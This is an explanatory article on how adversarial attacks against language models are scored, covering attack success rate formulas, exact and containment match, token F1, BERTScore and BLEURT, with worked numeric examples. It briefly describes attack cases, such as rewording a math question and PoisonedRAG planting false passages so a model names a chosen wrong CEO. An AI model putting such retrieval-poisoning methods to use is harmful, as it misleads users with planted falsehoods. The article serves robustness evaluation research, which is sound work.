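# Exact-match and semantic similarity metrics for scoring adversarial attacks on language models

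## What is measured when an attack on a language model is scored

An adversarial attack on a language model tries to make the model answer incorrectly by editing or extending its input in a way that wouldn't change the answer a person would want. Researchers use these attacks to find out how much a model's accuracy depends on incidental wording. They usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), a percentage calculated from hundreds or thousands of judgments about whether an answer is correct. A scorer, which can be any rule or model, makes these judgments. Some scorers compare strings of characters and others compare meanings, so two scorers can produce different success rates for the same answers.

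### One question, five texts

*Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a question from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems, beside the version its attack produced. In the original, Isabelle runs a bubble bath for every customer of a hotel with 13 rooms for couples and 14 single rooms. Each bath takes 10 ml of bubble bath, and the problem is to find how much she needs when the hotel is full. In the new version, Isabelle "is employed" at the hotel, she "prepares" the baths, and the single rooms are called single accommodations. The numbers are unchanged, and the answer is still (13 × 2 + 14) × 10 = 400 ml.

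Scoring this one attack involves five texts:

- the original input, which is the question in its first wording;
- the adversarial text, which is the question in its second wording;
- the reference answer, which the dataset records as correct (here 400);
- the clean answer, which the model gives to the original input;
- the attacked answer, which the model gives to the adversarial text.

Suppose the clean answer is 400 and the attacked answer is 270, because the model counted 27 rooms instead of the 40 guests the question asks about. Any sensible scorer would count this attack as successful. Most of the trouble in this field comes from less obvious cases, and from papers that use the word "success" while comparing different pairs of these five texts.

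### Is the attack fair, is the answer wrong, did the answer change?

Comparing the adversarial text with the original input shows whether the attack is fair. If the edit had changed 13 rooms to 31, the correct answer would have become 760, and a model that answered 760 would have been wrongly marked as failing. To prevent this, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, required a minimum similarity score between the two texts and had people check a sample. *MedFuzz* (2024), an attack on medical exam questions, instead requires that the edit leave the correct answer unchanged. Curation for *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a robustness benchmark, removed more than 85% of the examples that most attack methods had generated, some of them because the edit had changed the meaning or made it ambiguous.

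Whether an attacked answer is wrong depends on how it compares with the reference answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) scores each test separately on whether the model's number matches the reference within 0.1% and on how much the input text changed.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, had already argued for reporting both quantities when the target is a translation system. They measure the similarity between the original and altered inputs, and the relative fall in the output's score against the reference translation. For a single score, they add the two, and a sum above 1 means that the attack destroyed more meaning in the output than in the input. This sum can reverse a ranking based on output damage alone. Against one of their French-to-English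 models, unrestricted word substitution cut the output score by 25.6%, and swapping letters inside words cut it by 23.6%. But the inputs were only 0.74 similar after substitution, against 0.87 after letter swaps, so the sum is 1.10 for letter swaps and just under 1.00 for substitution.

Then there is the comparison of the attacked answer with the clean answer, which shows only whether the output changed. Say the model answers the original question with "400" and the reworded one with "With 40 guests at 10 ml each, she needs 400 ml." The string has changed completely and the answer is still correct. The hotel question allows four combinations:

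| Clean answer | Attacked answer | Changed? | Wrong after the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 270 | yes | yes |
| 400 | "she needs 400 ml" | in wording only | no |
| 270 | 400 | yes | no |
| 270 | 270 | no | yes |

For a classifier that picks one label from a fixed list, the difference hardly matters: if the clean label was right, any other label is wrong. Jin and colleagues worked with such classifiers, and they could define a successful attack as one that changes the model's label while their algorithm tested candidates against the true label. Free text breaks that equivalence, but the old definition has lived on. Zhang and colleagues state their condition for success as a changed output, and then compute their reported rates from agreement with the reference answer. A reader who applied the stated condition literally would count "she needs 400 ml" as a successful attack. (The same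 paper sets a BERTScore cut-off of 0.80, which is easy to mistake for a test of the answers. It applies to the questions.)

Some tools deliberately compare a model's outputs with each other rather than with a reference answer. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library for building attacks, offers two such goals for attacks on models that turn text into text: produce an output that shares no words with the original output, or lower the new output's BLEU score, a measure of overlapping word sequences, against the original. Measuring change is legitimate as long as the score is labeled as a measure of change. *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) reports a consistency rate, which measures agreement among a model's answers to variants of a question and can be perfect even when the answers are wrong. It separately reports a correctness rate,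 which credits a question only if the model gets every variant right.

### Clean accuracy, attack accuracy and attack success rate

Three quantities turn the verdicts into a result, and Zhang and colleagues define them in the form used here. Clean accuracy is the share of all items that the scorer marks correct before the attack. Attack accuracy is the share of all items that it marks correct both before and after. The attack success rate is the share of the initially correct items that it marks wrong afterwards:

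ASR = 1 − attack accuracy / clean accuracy

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model answers 80 correctly in their original wording, and 50 of those 80 remain correct under attack. Clean accuracy is 80% and attack accuracy is 50%, a drop of 30 percentage points. The attack success rate (ASR) is 1 − 50/80, or 37.5%. The drop and the ASR are both based on the same 30 lost answers, but the drop divides them by all 100 questions, while the ASR divides them by the 80 the model first answered correctly, because an attack can only succeed on an answer that was right before it.

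The gap between the accuracy drop and the ASR widens as clean accuracy falls. If a weaker model starts with 40 correct answers and loses 30, the drop is again 30 points but the ASR is 75%. The two measures can even rank models differently. In Zhang and colleagues' GSM8K results, GPT-4o loses more points than GPT-4 (32.5 against 25) but has the lower ASR (68% against 91%), because GPT-4 answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly before the attack. A high ASR on a model with low clean accuracy is therefore based on few items, which readers can't see if a paper reports only the ASR.

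The formula is also correct only if attack accuracy is calculated exactly as defined. Attacks sometimes turn a wrong answer into a correct one, as in the third row of the table above. Suppose the model correctly answers 6 of the 20 questions it first got wrong after they are reworded. Its plain accuracy on the adversarial texts is then 56%, and using that figure in the formula gives an ASR of 30%, although the attack still made 30 of the 80 correct answers wrong.

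In some published tables, the attack success rate (ASR) is correct by its own definition but cannot be recomputed from the accuracies printed next to it. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) counts an answer as correct if it is faithful to a supplied passage. It measures adversarial accuracy on the full dataset, but ASR only on the items the model got right before the attack. For one model and one attack, it reports a clean accuracy of 0.82, an adversarial accuracy of 0.60 and an ASR of 0.415. Computing ASR from the two accuracies, as (0.82 − 0.60) / 0.82, would give 0.27. If all three figures describe the same 100 questions, the attack spoiled 34 of the 82 correct answers and left at most 48, so at least 12 of the 60 correct answers under attack were to questions the model had first got wrong.

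Published formulas do not always settle such matters. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) defines the ASR as a sum of fractions, each dividing "wrong after the attack" by "correct before the attack", so the formula divides by zero for every item the model initially got wrong. Summing the numerators and denominators separately avoids this, but in the original invented test, where the attack corrected no wrong answers, it divides the 50 answers that were wrong after the attack by the 80 that were correct before it, giving 62.5%.

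A related measure, the Performance Drop Rate, uses any score that suits the task instead of verdicts. *PromptRobust* (2023) introduced it because absolute drops are hard to compare across models and datasets with different starting scores. The rate is one minus the ratio of the total score after the attack to the total score before, so it is negative when the attack improves the score. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) points out two problems with computing it item by item: a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as 0.875 but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as −7, so one improvement can cancel eight such falls in an average, and the rate is undefined for an item that starts at zero and improves. Michel and colleagues avoid negative values by setting every improvement to zero.

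### Any wrong answer, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted one, but the reverse does not hold. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) notes this in explaining why all the attacks it compares did worse when targeted.

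Scoring a targeted attack is trivial when the model must return one of a fixed set of options. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies such models. It treats each wrong option on each of 240 records as a separate target, 990 in all, and counts an attack as successful if the model returns exactly that option. As in the definition above, only initially correct items enter the ASR. The paper's "accuracy under attack" is stricter than attack accuracy on a single adversarial text, because a record counts only if the model was right at first and no attack on it could force any of the wrong options.

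Free text takes more care to score. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack that plants false passages in the database a model consults, to make it say, for instance, that the CEO of OpenAI is Tim Cook. The paper counts the attack as successful if the chosen name appears anywhere in the output, a rule known as containment match. It rejects exact match because that would treat "Sam Altman" and "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" as different answers. The paper computes its attack success rate (ASR) over all the target questions, although on one of the three datasets the model answered only 70% of them correctly without any attack. Its ASR is therefore not directly comparable with rates computed only on questions the model initially answered correctly.

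Untargeted and targeted attacks need different scorers. For an untargeted attack, the scorer compares the model's answer with the reference answer. If it is so strict that it rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, the attack looks more successful than it was. For a targeted attack, the comparison is with the attacker's answer, so an over-strict scorer makes the attack look less successful, for example by rejecting "It is Tim Cook" because the string is not "Tim Cook". The scorers also treat refusals differently. Sharma and colleagues found that the model declined, hedged or claimed to lack information in 56% of one method's successful attacks. An untargeted scorer counts these responses as wrong answers, while one that looks for a specific falsehood counts none of them as successes.

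### Comparing strings or comparing meanings

Exact match (EM) accepts an answer only if it equals the reference answer after a stated normalisation, such as converting both to lower case. It works well for answers like "400" but poorly for sentences, because a correct sentence can be worded in many ways.

A semantic similarity metric such as BERTScore or BLEURT scores how close two texts are in meaning, even when their wording differs. Someone then has to set a threshold to convert that score into a judgment of right or wrong.

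Exact match tends to mark correct answers as errors because of their wording. Similarity metrics risk the opposite mistake, accepting a wrong answer because it resembles the correct one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, describe how a response can keep most of its wording while a number or a medical condition in it changes. The sentence "She needs 270 ml in total" differs from the correct one only in the figure that answers the question.

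Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the problem in terms of measurement theory. They write about jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with harmful requests, but their argument also applies here. They separate the true criterion of success from the judge that stands in for it, and treat a reported ASR as an estimate of the rate that the true criterion would give. In the invented test that rate is 37.5%. If a scorer wrongly rejects 8 of the 50 answers that stayed correct, it reports 47.5%. If it wrongly accepts 8 of the 30 that went bad, it reports 27.5%. Two papers that ran the same attack on the same model could therefore differ by 20 points. These figures assume that the scorer made no mistakes on the clean answers, which it also has to score. Each correct clean answer that it wrongly rejects removes an item from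 the 80 used to calculate the rate.

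## Exact match and its looser variants

Exact match (EM) scoring takes three steps. The program extracts the answer from the model's output, normalises it by removing differences that the designer considers irrelevant, and compares the result with the reference answer. A failure at any step can produce a false wrong, which is a correct answer scored as wrong. The opposite error, a wrong answer scored as correct, is a false right.

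### Extraction, normalisation and comparison

Suppose a model writes "The answer is $1,200.00." and the dataset's reference answer is "1200". A simple scorer might take everything after "The answer is", which leaves "$1,200.00.". It then deletes the dollar sign, the commas, the final period and any decimal part made up only of zeros. The result is "1200", which matches the reference exactly.

Other correct outputs break the same scorer at different points:

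| Model's output | After extraction | After normalisation | Verdict | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is $1,200.00. | $1,200.00. | 1200 | correct | none |
| She owes $1,200.00. | nothing | nothing | wrong | extraction |
| The answer is 1.200,00. | 1.200,00. | 1.20000 | wrong | normalisation |
| The answer is 1.2 × 10³. | 1.2 × 10³. | 1.2 × 10³ | wrong | comparison |

The third output follows the convention of much of continental Europe, where a period separates thousands and a comma marks decimals, so deleting the comma turns twelve hundred into 1.2.

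Normalisation designed for prose can also damage numbers. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual convention for question answering, which comes from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD and converts text to lower case, then discards punctuation and articles. This usefully reduces "The NFL" to "nfl", but it also turns "$1,200.00" into "120000" and makes "12.5" and "125" identical, so a wrong number can pass.

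*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the errors that automatic answer checkers make, reports that answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that uses a tool called Math-Verify to parse the text after the model's reasoning. The checker accepts the answer if the resulting string equals the reference. Otherwise, it uses Math-Verify's own test of whether the two answers match. The developers found that parsing the reference directly could alter the expression, so they first wrapped it in the "boxed" command, which marks a final answer in mathematical typesetting. Unusual formatting and problems with several answers could still cause errors.

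### Comparing numbers instead of strings

Numeric match compares the two answers as numbers and accepts the model's answer if they are equal or differ by no more than a stated tolerance. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example of an error this prevents. A model gave the probability 0.028672 where the reference was 448/15625. The two are equal, but a rule-based checker required a fraction and rejected the decimal. Over 500 MATH problems, that checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none.

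A tolerance can accept wrong answers, including the off-by-one errors that are common in counting problems. The 0.1% margin in the perturbation study mentioned earlier would accept 1201 when the reference is 1200. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checker that accepts any answer off by one once the reference reaches 10,000, as a relative tolerance of 0.01% would.

Rule-based math checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* puts their precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, at 0.99 or higher. Their average recall, the share of correct answers they accept, is between 0.86 and 0.93. Recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58 on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

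*TinyV* (2025) sorts wrongly rejected math answers into seven classes with 31 subcategories. The largest source of these errors is differences in language, especially where the answer or the reference contains ordinary words. The other main sources are formatting and notation. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested a rule-based checker on 50,000 answers that the model Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, and the checker accepted only 22.2%. It did worst on lists and strings, and it also had trouble with multiple-choice questions when the model wrote out the text of an option instead of its letter. Some of the gap may be due to Gemini accepting wrong answers.

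### Token F1, containment match and alias lists

For answers in words, token F1 gives partial credit. It splits both texts into words and counts the words they share:

precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the dataset lists several references, the answer's final score is the highest it gets against any of them. This score is between 0 and 1, so evaluators have to choose a threshold to turn it into a pass-or-fail verdict.

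An alias list adds other acceptable wordings to the reference. It works with exact match or with containment match, which looks for the reference anywhere in the answer.

Take the question "What did the repair cost?" with the reference "1200 dollars". The alias list adds "twelve hundred dollars", and numeric match reads the last number written in digits. Here is how each rule scores four answers, two of them correct and two wrong:

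| Scorer | "1200 dollars" (correct) | "twelve hundred dollars" (correct paraphrase) | "1300 dollars" (wrong number) | "It was not 1200 dollars" (reference negated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | accepts | rejects (error) | rejects | rejects |
| Numeric match | accepts | rejects (error) | rejects | accepts (error) |
| Containment match | accepts | rejects (error) | rejects | accepts (error) |
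| Exact match with aliases | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Containment with aliases | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts (error) |
| Token F1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Token F1 ranks both wrong answers above the correct paraphrase, so no threshold can separate the correct answer from the wrong ones. The paraphrase shares only the word "dollars" with the reference. The negated sentence contains the whole reference and loses points only for its three extra words.

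Exact match with aliases makes no errors in this table, but only because somebody anticipated the paraphrase. It would still reject "She paid twelve hundred dollars." Researchers have built alias lists automatically from Wikipedia and the Freebase database, which helps with nicknames and alternative spellings. However, Kamalloo and colleagues point out that such sources rarely have entries for numbers or common phrases, and that their wording may not match the reference.

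### How these scorers compare with human judgment

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, compared lexical scorers with human judgments. They collected five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, which are real Google searches, and 1,938 quiz questions from TriviaQA. They had already removed questions whose answers change over time and reference answers with severe errors. The researchers judged every answer themselves. On samples of 500 answers per system and dataset, two annotators' agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.86 to 1.00.

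They used exact match for DPR + FiD, a system that retrieves passages and answers in about five tokens on average. For the other four, whose answers averaged 31 to 50 tokens, they used containment. The table gives the percentage of answers that the lexical scorer and people accepted, and the gap between them in points:

| System | Natural Questions: scorer | Natural Questions: people | Gap | TriviaQA: scorer | TriviaQA: people | Gap |
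|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 59.2 | 68.9 | 9.7 | 73.5 | 81.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 14.8 | 71.0 | 78.4 | 7.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9 | 73.0 | 15.1 | 76.7 | 84.5 | 7.8 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 | 17.0 | 82.1 | 90.2 | 8.1 |
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 | 14.5 | 81.6 | 89.6 | 8.0 |

On Natural Questions, the scorer underestimated the chat systems by 14.5 to 17 points, even though it applied the more lenient rule to them. It also placed DPR + FiD above ChatGPT-3.5, while people preferred the latter. Across all five systems, the scorer rejected about one in five correct answers on this dataset. These rejections made up 14.7% of its verdicts, while wrong answers marked correct made up 1.1%.

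Wang and colleagues then classified 100 errors for each system. With exact match on DPR + FiD, nearly half were partial matches, such as "Leonardo" for "Leonardo da Vinci". Paraphrases made up 29% to 60% of the errors on the chat systems. Other errors came from details as small as word order in a date, because containment does not match "8 September 2010" to a sentence that says "September 8, 2010".

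Kamalloo and colleagues used a smaller sample of 301 questions from NQ-open, a version of Natural Questions with short answers, and collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 models. Two annotators judged each answer without knowing whether it came from a model or from the dataset, and could search the web for evidence. A third settled their 202 disagreements. The models' accuracy averaged 24 points higher under human judgment than under exact match. Exact match also ranked the models poorly. Its Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.23, where 1 would mean identical order, and token F1's was 0.37.

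People accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half meant the same as the reference, but only 10.1% were explanatory sentences containing the reference word for word, which containment is designed to accept. Another 14% involved ambiguous questions or incorrect references, such as "K'iche" for the largest ethnic group in Mexico. Wang and colleagues kept references that had only factual errors and judged answers against them, so their figures only partly reflect this problem.

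Writing the reference as a pattern that allows for variations helps somewhat. On CuratedTREC, an older dataset that uses such patterns, scores averaged 9.9 points below human judgment. The comparison is approximate because the questions were different and only seven of the 12 models were tested.

Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, examined individual pairs of answers instead of overall accuracy. They used 939 pairs from SQuAD, 423 from its German counterpart GermanQuAD and 3,559 from NQ-open, all with human labels from 0 (different or incorrect) to 2 (equivalent or correct). For a question about whether the NFL or the Premier League makes more money, the reference answer was "National Football League" and the model's answer was "the NFL". People marked the model's answer as definitely correct, but it scored zero on both exact match and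 token F1.

Such cases matter because 85% of the NQ-open pairs have no words in common. Token F1 gives all of them zero, so it can't distinguish the good answers from the bad ones. Most are wrong, but the paper's figures imply that roughly one in five received a human label of 1 or 2. Where the answers share words, F1's rank correlation with the human labels is 0.58 on SQuAD and 0.41 on NQ-open. Where they don't, the best semantic metric in the study reached only 0.40 on SQuAD and 0.26 on NQ-open. Names were the largest source of error for the semantic metrics.

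### When a change of format counts as a successful attack

Adversarial text can change how a model presents its answer without changing the answer. A reworded question might lead the model to explain its reasoning, write a number in words or reply in another language. If the scorer accepts the answer to the original question but rejects the answer to the reworded one, it counts the attack as successful. Suppose all 80 initially correct answers in the earlier test of 100 questions stay correct, but 20 are now full sentences. Exact match would give an attack success rate (ASR) of 25% when the true rate is zero.

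Even without a change of format, an over-strict scorer can inflate the rate. Let A be the true ASR and r the share of correct attacked answers that the scorer accepts. If the scorer never accepts wrong answers, and its errors before and after the attack are unrelated, then:

measured ASR = 1 − r × (1 − A)

Rejected clean answers don't affect the result of this formula, because they reduce the number of initially correct items and the number of survivors in the same proportion. With r = 0.8, about the rate that Wang and colleagues found on Natural Questions, an attack with no effect would appear to succeed 20% of the time, and an attack with a true success rate of 37.5% would appear to succeed 50% of the time.

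In practice, the scorer's errors before and after the attack are correlated, which reduces the inflation. If a reference lacks a common alias, the scorer will probably reject the answer both times, and the question is left out of the calculation. *Checking the Checkers* cites a correlation of 0.53 among checker failures on eight answers to the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. This protection is lost when the answer's format changes under attack, because the scorer accepts the clean answer and then wrongly rejects the attacked one.

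Kamalloo and colleagues showed how much answer format can affect exact-match scores. They tested InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, with the question alone and with 64 example questions and answers placed before it. With the examples, its exact-match score rose 21.3 points, from 12.6% to 33.9%, but its score from human judges rose only 4.4 points, from 71.4% to 75.8%. The examples probably did more to shorten the model's answers than to make them correct.

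Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in *Flaw or Artifact?*, using ordinary rewordings of the instructions. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each and compared conventional scoring with a language-model judge. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the average correlation between model rankings from different templates was 0.59 when token F1 scored the answers (according to the paper's table; its text says 0.40) and 0.87 when the judge did. On MATH, where the conventional scorer simplified expressions and tested whether they were equivalent, both methods gave 0.96. So a rule-based scorer can be stable if its normalisation is good enough.

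In their most dramatic example, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, and this variation almost disappeared with the judge. But the conventional scorer there compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options instead of matching strings, so the result is weak evidence about exact match.

Some of the sensitivity to wording is real. People judged answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and their verdicts were the same across templates for 73% of the questions. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that wording has little effect on correctness. For attacks, the other 27% matters more, because an attacker looks for a wording that makes the model fail.

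### When an answer mentions the reference and rejects it

Containment match avoids many of these false successes because it ignores the words around the reference, but for the same reason it can accept a wrong answer. A model asked who wrote *The Great Gatsby* might say that Hemingway and F. Scott Fitzgerald were friends, without saying which of them wrote the book. Wang and colleagues use a similar example to illustrate the problem. Short numerical references are especially risky, since "26" also appears in "126" and "1926".

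False matches under containment make untargeted attacks look weaker and targeted attacks look stronger. Suppose the reference answer is "1200 dollars". If an untargeted attack makes the model answer "The quote was 1200 dollars, but the repair cost 1300 dollars", containment finds the reference and marks the answer as correct. In a targeted attack aiming for "1300 dollars", the model might reply, "One document says 1300 dollars, but the invoice shows 1200 dollars." The model has resisted the attack, but a scorer that searches for the attacker's answer records a success. A scorer that searches for the reference would mark the same reply as correct.

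Wrong answers marked right were rare in Wang and colleagues' data, at 1.1%, but those answers came from ordinary questions. The rate may not hold under attack, because models that see a true claim and a planted false one side by side have more reason to mention both.

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses containment to score a targeted attack on systems that retrieve documents before answering. The attack succeeds if the response contains the target answer or any paraphrase from a list of aliases. With the aliases, the scorer misses fewer successes, for example when a model writes "twenty-six" instead of "26". But each alias could also produce a false success if the response mentions it only to reject it.

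The containment rule gave a success rate of 92% on Natural Questions, compared with 87% from human judges. The rates were 86% and 88% on HotpotQA, and 80% for both on MS MARCO. These totals are close, but false positives and false negatives can cancel out. On Natural Questions, the rule and the human judges must have disagreed on at least 5% of verdicts, and on HotpotQA the rule missed more successes than it wrongly counted.

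The experimental setup also favored agreement. The researchers prompted the model to give its answer after "Final answer:" and limited responses to 100 tokens. This left the model little room to mention a number and then reject it, so the check is weaker evidence for using containment on longer, unconstrained responses.

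## How BERTScore and BLEURT compute a score

Suppose the question is why a football match ended early, the reference answer is "because of rain", and the model answers "due to heavy rain". The answer fails both exact match and containment match, and its token F1 is only 0.29 because it shares just one word with the reference. Developers of machine translation constantly face this problem, since a good translation rarely repeats the reference word for word. BERTScore and BLEURT come largely from that field, and researchers later used them to score answers.

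### Words as vectors

Both metrics start from embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent words. In older systems such as Word2Vec and GloVe, each word has one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A language model such as BERT instead processes the whole sentence and gives each token (a word or a piece of one) a contextual embedding, a vector that depends on the words around it. The smaller version of BERT has 12 successive layers, each of which recalculates every token's vector of 768 numbers.

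Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths removes the effect of length. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors with opposite directions.

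### BERTScore step by step

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced the counting of shared words with a comparison of embeddings. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the reference and the answer through a language model separately, and take one vector per token from a chosen layer.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every answer token and every reference token.
3. Match each token to the most similar token in the other text, and average these best similarities. The average over the answer's tokens is precision, and the average over the reference's tokens is recall.
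4. Combine precision and recall into F1, using the same formula as token F1.

If the reference has m tokens, the answer has n tokens, and S(i, j) is the similarity between reference token i and answer token j, the formulas are:

recall R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ S(i, j)

precision P = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ S(i, j)

Here is the calculation for the four-token answer about rain. The similarities are invented, but they lie in a realistic range:

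| Answer token | because | of | rain | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| due | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| to | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| heavy | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| rain | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| **Best match** | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 | |

Precision is the average of the last column, (0.94 + 0.92 + 0.88 + 0.98) / 4 = 0.930. Recall is the average of the bottom row, (0.94 + 0.92 + 0.98) / 3 = 0.947. Together they give an F1 of 0.938.

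The word "rain" scores 0.98 with itself instead of 1 because its neighbors differ in the two texts. "Heavy" has no counterpart in the reference, but the procedure still matches it to the nearest token, "rain", even though the answer's own "rain" has already been matched to that token. An extra or wrong token therefore lowers the average only slightly, which is one reason a wrong number or an added "not" can have so little effect on the score.

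An optional refinement gives rare words more weight, using inverse document frequency (idf). For a token w:

idf(w) = −log(share of the reference texts that contain w)

Each best match then counts in proportion to the token's idf. Suppose 50 of 100 reference answers contain "of", 20 contain "because" and one contains "rain". Using natural logarithms, the weights are 0.69, 1.61 and 4.61, and recall rises from 0.947 to 0.965 because the near-perfect match on "rain" now has most of the weight. The real calculation also adds a small correction for unknown tokens. The software leaves idf weighting off by default. According to its package page, PyPI's *BERTScore*, the improvement was inconsistent, and the weights become unreliable when there are few reference texts.

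BERTScore can give very different results depending on the language model and layer used. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues tested 12 models and chose the layer of each that agreed best with human ratings of translations. For English, the software defaults to layer 17 of a model called RoBERTa-large. On answer pairs from NQ-open that share at least one word, Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus found that BERTScore's rank correlation with human labels was 0.14 with the second layer of a small BERT model and 0.45 with the last layer of a model trained to compare sentences. The software's PyPI page recommends that papers report a code that records the model, layer, weighting and software version.

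With BERT and RoBERTa models, the software also cuts off any text after 510 tokens. If a model reasons at length before stating its answer, the scorer may discard the answer.

### Why raw scores cluster near the top

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but raw BERTScores for English usually fall in a narrow band near 1. An example in Lightning AI's software documentation compares the target summary "the recession is ending" with a generated one about GDP growth and falling unemployment. The texts share almost no words, but the score is 0.9075.

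The geometry of the embeddings is part of the explanation. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the cosine similarity of randomly chosen words in three language models. In nearly every layer, the vectors occupied a narrow cone, so even unrelated words had similar vectors. The average similarity in the last layer of GPT-2 was close to 1, whereas it would be zero if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions.

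Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the effect to a few dimensions. They sampled 500,000 token pairs from Wikipedia text and calculated how much each of the vectors' 768 dimensions contributed to the cosine similarity. In the last layer of a 12-layer RoBERTa model, the average similarity was 0.745, and two dimensions accounted for more than 92% of it. The average was only 0.130 for the older Word2Vec vectors and 0.104 for GloVe.

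A few dimensions of the token vectors can determine which tokens look most alike. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed a single dimension from the vectors in BERT's 11th layer, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. Standardising the vectors, which puts every dimension on the same scale, brought the similarities closer to human judgments. They did not test RoBERTa-large, BERTScore's default model for English, so the size of the effect could be different there.

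The matching step raises the score further because BERTScore uses each token's highest similarity to any token in the other text, not its average similarity. Even unrelated sentences often share common words and punctuation, which can match closely.

To make the numbers easier to read, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues introduced baseline rescaling. They paired random sentences from web pages to make a million unrelated pairs for each language and model, and took their average BERTScore as the baseline, b. A raw score s then becomes:

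rescaled score = (s − b) / (1 − b)

After rescaling, an average pair of unrelated sentences scores 0 and a perfect match still scores 1. In an example on PyPI, a raw F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83 for the default English model. With that baseline, the score for the answer about rain falls from 0.938 to 0.64. An average unrelated pair, with a raw score of about 0.83, would pass a raw cut-off of 0.80.

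Rescaling spreads the scores over a wider range without changing their order. It also leaves the embeddings unchanged, so it cannot correct a misleading match between two tokens.

### BLEURT learns to predict a human rating

BERTScore takes its embeddings from a trained model, but people wrote the rule that turns them into a score. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, trained a model to produce the score itself. BLEURT feeds the reference and the answer into BERT together. BERT returns a vector v for a special marker at the start of the input, and a final layer converts it into one number:

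predicted rating = W × v + c

Training adjusts the weights W, the constant c and all of BERT's own parameters to minimise the squared difference between the predicted rating and the human rating.

Human ratings are scarce, so Sellam and colleagues first trained the model on artificial examples. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions in three ways:

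- They blanked out words and had BERT fill the gaps, which changes the wording but keeps the sentence fluent.
- They translated passages into another language and back, which mostly produces paraphrases, with some realistic translation errors.
- They deleted random words from some of the results, to imitate truncated or defective output.

BLEURT learned to predict nine automatic signals for each of these pairs, which no person had rated. Four of the signals are BERTScore, two measures of word overlap (BLEU and ROUGE), and a classifier's estimate of whether one text entails or contradicts the other. Four more come from translation models and estimate how likely one text is to turn into the other when translated into French or German and back. The last records how the altered version was made.

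BLEURT then learned from real human ratings, collected for an annual competition in evaluating translations into English. Only 5,360 ratings were available for the 2017 competition. On that year's test, the average Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.625 for BLEURT, 0.580 for BERTScore with RoBERTa and 0.324 for BLEU. In 2019, on noisier test data, the gap between BLEURT and BERTScore was smaller, with correlations of 0.338 and 0.320.

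The artificial examples matter most when the texts being scored differ from the rated texts used in training. Sellam and colleagues tested this by training BLEURT on poor translations and evaluating it on good ones. Without the artificial examples, its agreement with human ratings soon fell below BLEU's. With them, it fell below the older metrics only in the most extreme test, which used about 12% of the training ratings. Answers produced under attack also differ from the translations BLEURT learned from, but the experiment did not test such answers.

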